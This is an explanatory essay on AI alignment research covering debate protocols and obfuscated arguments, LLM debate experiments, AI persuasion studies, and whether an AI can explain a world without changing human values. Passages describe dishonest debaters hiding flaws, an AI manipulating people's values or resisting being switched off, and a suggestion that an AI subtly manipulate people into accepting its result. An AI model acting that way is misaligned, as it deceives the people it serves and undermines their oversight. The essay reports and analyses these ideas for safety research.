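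An argument is stable if small errors in its parts can't have a large effect on its conclusion. More precisely, it is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Most studies will still favour the drug unless about a sixth of all the studies turn out to be seriously flawed, which makes ρ equal to 4. If each study has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. By contrast, a proof with a hundred essential steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, is certain to be wrong if the errors are arranged so that exactly one step always fails.

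Unfortunately, the claim that a world is not a hellworld looks more like the proof than the drug trials. The claim that nobody is being tortured anywhere, for example, is false if it is wrong about even one region. When an argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it to be safe, even if it is correct. This would protect us from terrible worlds, but we would also turn down good ones whose defenders couldn't find a more robust argument.

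In an earlier post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) report that stable arguments exist whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. Ten inspections of a region would help, but not if all the inspectors relied on the same faulty camera. The judge would need a way to know that the inspections were independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often people can find such evidence in practice. The theory has since changed, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem that came from how an earlier preprint defined stability.

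Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments that are long and fragile from dishonest ones that look just like them, and a protocol that rejects both does not do this. Irving generally agreed. He told another commenter that the method also requires Bob to know what Alice knows, as he might if they were copies of the same model. A more capable Alice could hide flaws that Bob would never suspect.

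Charlie Steiner, who had argued against indescribable heavenworlds, asked what would happen if judges were biased, for instance by always finding cheerful claims probable and gloomy ones improbable. Since Alice chooses the claims, he thought she could exploit the bias and leave Bob without a defence. Irving called this a big issue. He said some protocols may be robust to certain kinds of systematic error, but if people would reach the wrong answer even after examining every branch of the argument, a faster method can't be relied on to correct them. This matters for hellworlds that look irresistibly good, since the claims in their favour would presumably be very cheerful.

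*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists what else debate would need, including good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that the AIs explore enough possibilities during training. With all of these, the institute thinks debate could give an AI the right training objective. Continued training could then make the AI pursue that objective well enough in low-stakes settings, but choosing a whole world is an extremely high-stakes decision.

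### Trying it out

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play Alice and Bob. They used questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages several thousand words long. Both players started as copies of a small model with about one billion parameters, and larger language models stood in for the human judge. Bob learned from the judge's verdicts after every round of training, and Alice learned after every fifth round through reinforcement learning, which rewarded her for successful play.

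Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent with no clear upward trend. Alice's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and her behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In one debate with the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability of about one half, although he had access to the passage.

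Guan and Hou's abstract says that the players settled into degenerate strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no information, but their detailed results mostly show players that failed to learn at all. They attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and how language models learn, but they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. They did not test obfuscated arguments directly. A good equilibrium in theory may therefore be hard to reach by training, but the experiment is weak evidence about how highly capable debaters would behave.

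According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges, and there are some signs that debate makes the judges more accurate on standard sets of questions. Irving thinks the experiments since Barnes's have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and he wants more of them to involve people. Barnes would like to see well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with the arguments. She would also ask whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether debate improves their judgments. A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time may do much better than one without debate and still approve one hellworld in ten.

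These experiments need questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could score the judges. Jacob Pfau, in the same discussion as Barnes and Irving, suggested a question that comes closer to a matter of judgement. Two AIs see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses another particular theorem, and a judge who can't see the proof has to decide. A dishonest AI could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the judge would need a sense of which proof a textbook author would find natural. The experimenters can still check the textbook to see who was right, but there is nothing similar to check when the question is whether a whole world is good.

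## Can an AI explain a world to us without changing what we value?

John Maxwell asked for evidence that an AI could describe far fewer things to us if it had to leave our values unchanged. Armstrong responded by asking whether Maxwell could imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without his values changing. Sotala replied that the lecture would mainly change instrumental values, the things we want for the sake of something else, rather than terminal values, the things we want for themselves. Someone who learns that a charity wastes its money may stop donating, but she will still care about the people she hoped to help.

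If Sotala is right, we have little to fear from a long explanation, because it mostly corrects our beliefs about how to get what we already want. Armstrong answered that in many areas we have no terminal values until someone presents us with the problem. We then develop values that often depend on the phrasing, and we stick to them. His example was a survey about Soviet and American journalists visiting each other's countries.

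### The journalists

Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), which discusses a book on survey questions by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, gives the wording. One question asked whether the United States should let in Communist reporters from other countries to "send back to their papers the news as they see it". The other asked whether a Communist country like Russia should do the same for American reporters. Armstrong had already discussed the results in an earlier post, *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. The percentages in favour were:

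| | Communist reporters in the US | American reporters in the USSR |
|---|---|---|
| Communist question first | 36% | 66% |
| American question first | 73% | 90% |

Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, trace the experiment to Hyman and Sheatsley, who published it in 1950 using answers from 1948. They give the lowest figure as 37 per cent. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect in the same direction.

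The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. People who have just demanded access for American reporters realise it would be unfair to refuse it to the other side. Stark and colleagues tested the norm with a similar pair of questions, on whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to contribute to political campaigns. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, support for business contributions was about four to six percentage points higher when the question about unions came first. In the original American experiment of 1947, the difference was ten points. Better-educated people were no less susceptible to the effect of question order.

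This explanation fits Sotala's view at least as well as Armstrong's. The respondents may have valued fairness all along, and the first question may only have reminded them of it. Armstrong similarly thinks most of them had some mild attachment to both press freedom and their country, and the first question made them focus on one of these. The survey also can't show whether people stuck to their answers. But it does show that one earlier question can double support for a policy, so even an honest AI could influence our answers through its choice of what to explain first.

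### Which verdict counts?

Suppose W contains a trillion people whose lives are drab but just worth living. A, the trustworthy AI, explains W to Anna, who has never thought about how to compare populations. A could begin by telling her that every inhabitant is glad to be alive. Anna decides that each such life makes a world better, and when she learns how drab the lives are, she still thinks a trillion of them make a splendid world. Or A could begin with the drabness. Anna decides that what matters is how well people live, and when she hears that there are a trillion of them, she is appalled. In both cases she hears the same truths and ends up understanding W better than before.

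One explanation would make Anna reject W and another would make her approve of it, so we can't call W bad by her values just because some true explanation would make her reject it. We need a rule for deciding which of her verdicts counts.

Armstrong considers a similar case in *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*. He imagines simulating someone's first encounter with population ethics a hundred times, varying the presentation slightly. In 45 simulations the person comes to favour total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's well-being. In 15 the person favours average utilitarianism, which ranks them by well-being per person, and in 40 some compromise. Armstrong assumes there is nothing more to learn about the person's potential opinions. He calls what remains fuzziness, because unlike uncertainty it doesn't go away when we know more.

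Armstrong describes several ways to resolve it, and they can disagree about W. Suppose Anna's simulations come out the same way, and that W scores +1 on the total view, −1 on the average view and −0.2 on the compromise. If we adopt the most common view, W is wonderful, at +1. If we weight the three views by how often she reaches them, W scores 0.22, which is mildly good. Equal weights give about −0.07, and a rule that gives most influence to the lowest score puts W close to −1. Armstrong regards all these approaches as valid until we have defined a way of settling such cases. A can explain all of this to Anna, but it can't determine whether W is a hellworld by learning more about her.

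One commenter on Armstrong's earlier post recalled a legend that the ancient Sumerians reconsidered their sober decisions while drunk and their drunken decisions while sober, and acted only when both agreed. Under this rule, Anna would accept W only if she approved of it after both explanations. This is cautious, but if she had to approve after every possible explanation, hardly any world would pass. Somebody also has to choose the rule, and Armstrong remarks that if our drunk and sober values differ, we will probably be sober when we decide whether the drunk ones count.

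### Ten minutes of conversation

In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) points out that we see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with, but most of us object to brainwashing people into obedience. He asks what we should think if the two became the same thing.

Recent experiments give some idea of what an AI can do in that time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with language models for an average of nine minutes. They rated their agreement with political opinions before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also measured whether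 participants signed a petition after talking to an AI, and found that the conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour.

These effects are much weaker than brainwashing, but the models were also far from superintelligent. The experiments measured opinions and actions, not terminal values. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. Researchers assigned people to chatbots from four companies, short videos of human advocates or a placebo, then asked about immigration or the minimum wage. Someone who turns against the minimum wage because a chatbot convinces her that it eliminates jobs may care about poor people as much as before. To detect a deeper change, researchers could check whether the conversation also changed her views on unrelated questions that involve the same value.

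### Plans that people honestly approve

In 2023, Charlie Steiner argued that an AI could get people to approve a bad plan without deceiving them, because true statements in the right order can convince people of too many things. The AI need not intend to manipulate anyone, because developers who train it on human approval, or search for plans that people will approve, will tend to get persuasive plans.

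Some of these plans would be straightforwardly bad, like that of King Midas, who really did want more gold but forgot that he would also need to eat. Under other, indirect plans, the AI would learn more about the world and then use some procedure to decide what to do. Steiner compares an AI that keeps modifying its own desires to water flowing downhill. He would not want the water to end up in the Atlantic Ocean, because so many rivers flow there that the water retains little trace of where it came from. Similarly, a procedure could start from our values, as Armstrong requires, and reach a result that it would also have reached from very different values, in which case it is hard to see why we should call the result ours.

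Steiner argues that a plan can be bad even if people knowingly approve it, because approval is only one kind of evidence about what they value. Other evidence includes their behaviour, what their brains respond to with pleasure, and what they would approve of later. These usually roughly agree, but they may diverge when someone selects plans for approval alone. Anyone could have explained Midas's mistake to him in a sentence, and Steiner accepts that a fault which is sufficiently hard to notice isn't a fault at all, so he is not claiming that indescribable hellworlds are possible.

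One commenter expected that people with a superintelligent, honest AI would first ask it which questions they would regret asking, judged by their current values. This precaution would have saved Midas, but it might not save an auditor in another of Steiner's examples, who finds details of an AI's plan so intriguing that he revises his standards for judging plans. He may never regret approving the plan, although it would have horrified him the day before.

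Another commenter doubted that an AI could tell us anything without misleading us about something, because whatever it says will make some of our expectations more accurate and others less so. The most we can ask is that it doesn't mislead us about anything we consider important, which requires it to know what we consider important. If so, Armstrong's trustworthy AI would need to know a good deal about our values before we could rely on its explanations to find out what they are.

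### An AI that makes us easier to please

Demski described a more direct danger in his 2021 follow-up to Wentworth's post. An AI whose goal is to satisfy our values might change them to make them easier to satisfy. If Anna wants to play the piano well, convincing her that she never liked music might be easier than helping her learn.

One solution he considers is for the AI to serve the human only as she is now. Anna currently wants to play the piano, so the AI gains nothing by making her lose interest in music later. The drawback is that the AI's goal changes whenever she does, and it may undo on Tuesday what it did on Monday. Demski notes that the AI would be only as inconsistent as Anna herself. A commenter replied that this doesn't make it as safe as Anna, because a far more capable AI can do more damage by being inconsistent.

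Alternatively, the AI could permanently serve Anna as she was when she switched it on. This would give it a stable goal, but if she later came to want something else, it would have a reason to manipulate her or stop her from switching it off.

Demski also discusses an idea he attributes to Armstrong, which is to have the AI plan as if it could not influence people's values by manipulating them. Somebody would first have to specify which kinds of influence count as manipulation. The AI's plans might also make no sense in the real world. Suppose it has to treat its creator, Sally, as immune to manipulation, and she is in a room with Ben, who is just as easily swayed. Whatever the AI says, it will plan for them to react differently, although they will react the same way.

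Serving the present Anna would also mean going by the verdict on W that she holds before A explains anything. But if Armstrong is right about how we form values, she may have no verdict on W until A starts explaining.

### Allowing for values we forgot to mention

An AI might do less harm if it took into account how poorly we describe our own values. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) proposes giving the AI a best guess at our values and a model of how wrong that guess may be.

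Armstrong's example is a robot crossing a grid to reach a flag. It loses 1 point for every turn it takes and 100 for running over a baby. With only these penalties, it will avoid the baby but smash the vases, which we also value. Armstrong therefore has it treat the baby as one example of the things people don't want crushed. From other examples, it learns that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby. It then loses 10/6 points on average, or about 1.7, for running over an unknown object, so it will take one extra turn to avoid the object, but not two.

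People may also underestimate how many things they care about. Suppose that in hindsight they value one object in three, but they first estimate one in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, and stop there. The robot can notice that they keep revising upward and move to one in three on its own. The expected penalty for each unknown object is then about 3.3 points, so a three-turn detour is worthwhile.

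The robot can do this because it already has a number for the proportion of objects that people value. Armstrong asks whether we might be uncertain about our values in a way that the AI's model can't include. He thinks such uncertainty is "far more likely to exist, than the indescribable hellworld". The comparison makes sense because a hellworld is describable if an AI can explain it once the question comes up, but the AI's model has to allow for this uncertainty in advance.

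Another commenter, Wei Dai, gave an example in which we tell the AI that a certain kind of computation has no value either way, and express no doubt about it, when in fact it is extremely bad. How would the AI work out that we were wrong? Armstrong replied that this part of his proposal was "more aspirational". But Wei Dai's computations could easily be Armstrong's tortured simulations, and an AI that was certain they didn't matter would have no reason to check whether they were suffering.

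An omission like this can be disastrous under strong optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if everything we care about competes for the same limited resources, maximising a measure of only some of it eventually drives the rest to the lowest possible level. Neth's example, in which maximising happiness drove beauty to zero, illustrates this theorem.

### Is it enough for the right values to be on the list?

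Demski replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. If it is dangerous to optimise one description of our values that is not quite right, he asks, why would it be safe to optimise a weighted average of many, when the average is also not quite right?

Even if the true description of our values is on the AI's list, it may have no effect on what the AI does unless it has more than half the weight. Suppose it has a weight of 0.4, and rival descriptions that all imply the same goal share the other 0.6. Each side's score is the fraction of the world's resources that it gets. Every unit of resources that the AI moves to the rivals gains 0.6 and loses 0.4, so the AI gives them everything instead of leaving 40 per cent for our values.

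Armstrong answered that this is correct only if what we value is roughly proportional to resources. He thinks our values have steep losses, meaning that things get much worse if we lose a key ingredient. Suppose a tenth of the resources secures nine-tenths of what we care about. If the AI gives everything to the rivals, the weighted score is 0.6. If it reserves a tenth for us, each side gets 0.9 of what it wants, so the weighted score is 0.9. With these numbers, the AI will protect us if the true description has a weight above 0.1.

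For this to work, the AI needs to know that our losses are steep, and Armstrong says we have to include this kind of information. Demski agreed that some further assumption was necessary, but he was not sure he wanted one about resources. He found another argument more promising: all the descriptions on the list would be generalisations from the same evidence about people, so it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing another. But he didn't think this was quite enough. Neither argument helps if the true description is missing from the list or if, as Demski suspects, no true description exists.

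Steiner is sure that humans have no single set of true values. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he argues that humans are physical systems, and that even complete knowledge of someone's brain would leave room for different accounts of what that person wants, several of which may be acceptable. These accounts mostly agree in familiar situations but diverge in sufficiently strange worlds. Someone who believes in true values will worry that the AI may follow the wrong account there and miss a world that is wonderful according to the right account alone. Steiner replies that these strange worlds contain no indescribable heavenworld. Instead, the whole notion of human preferences breaks down there, which he considers bad in itself. He therefore wants an AI to be cautious about taking us to such places, and to interpret us in ways that we would approve of.

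A commenter pointed out that every option may be unfamiliar, especially if we want AIs to invent new technologies. Steiner's caution also makes it harder to learn from an explanation of a strange world. If our preferences have broken down there, we may learn little more from Anna's horror at the trillion drab lives than from her delight.

Armstrong tried to avoid that problem in a June 2019 research agenda, which describes how to combine a person's conflicting preferences into one consistent set. He would collect those preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, because a long description could sway the person's opinions. Short questions protect the person's existing values but can't convey much about a world as complicated as W.

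The agenda mentions hellworlds only briefly. Armstrong says someone might fear siren worlds, or take comfort in thinking that we can never encounter an indescribable hellworld. He thinks these thoughts fit awkwardly among a person's ordinary preferences and are more useful for judging whether the finished set is any good. But he relies on similar reasoning when he argues that even a rough approximation of the set would avoid most disasters. For example, an AI might consider ending all meaningful human contact because it is sometimes painful. We can see that most people would hate this, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. He adds that we should be able to understand any way the method could fail.

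Even if the method worked, people might reject the result simply because a machine had told them what they really wanted. Armstrong suggests involving people in constructing the result. He also suggests that if we were confident it was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter warned that if people discovered the manipulation, they might rebel even more and trust the AI less.
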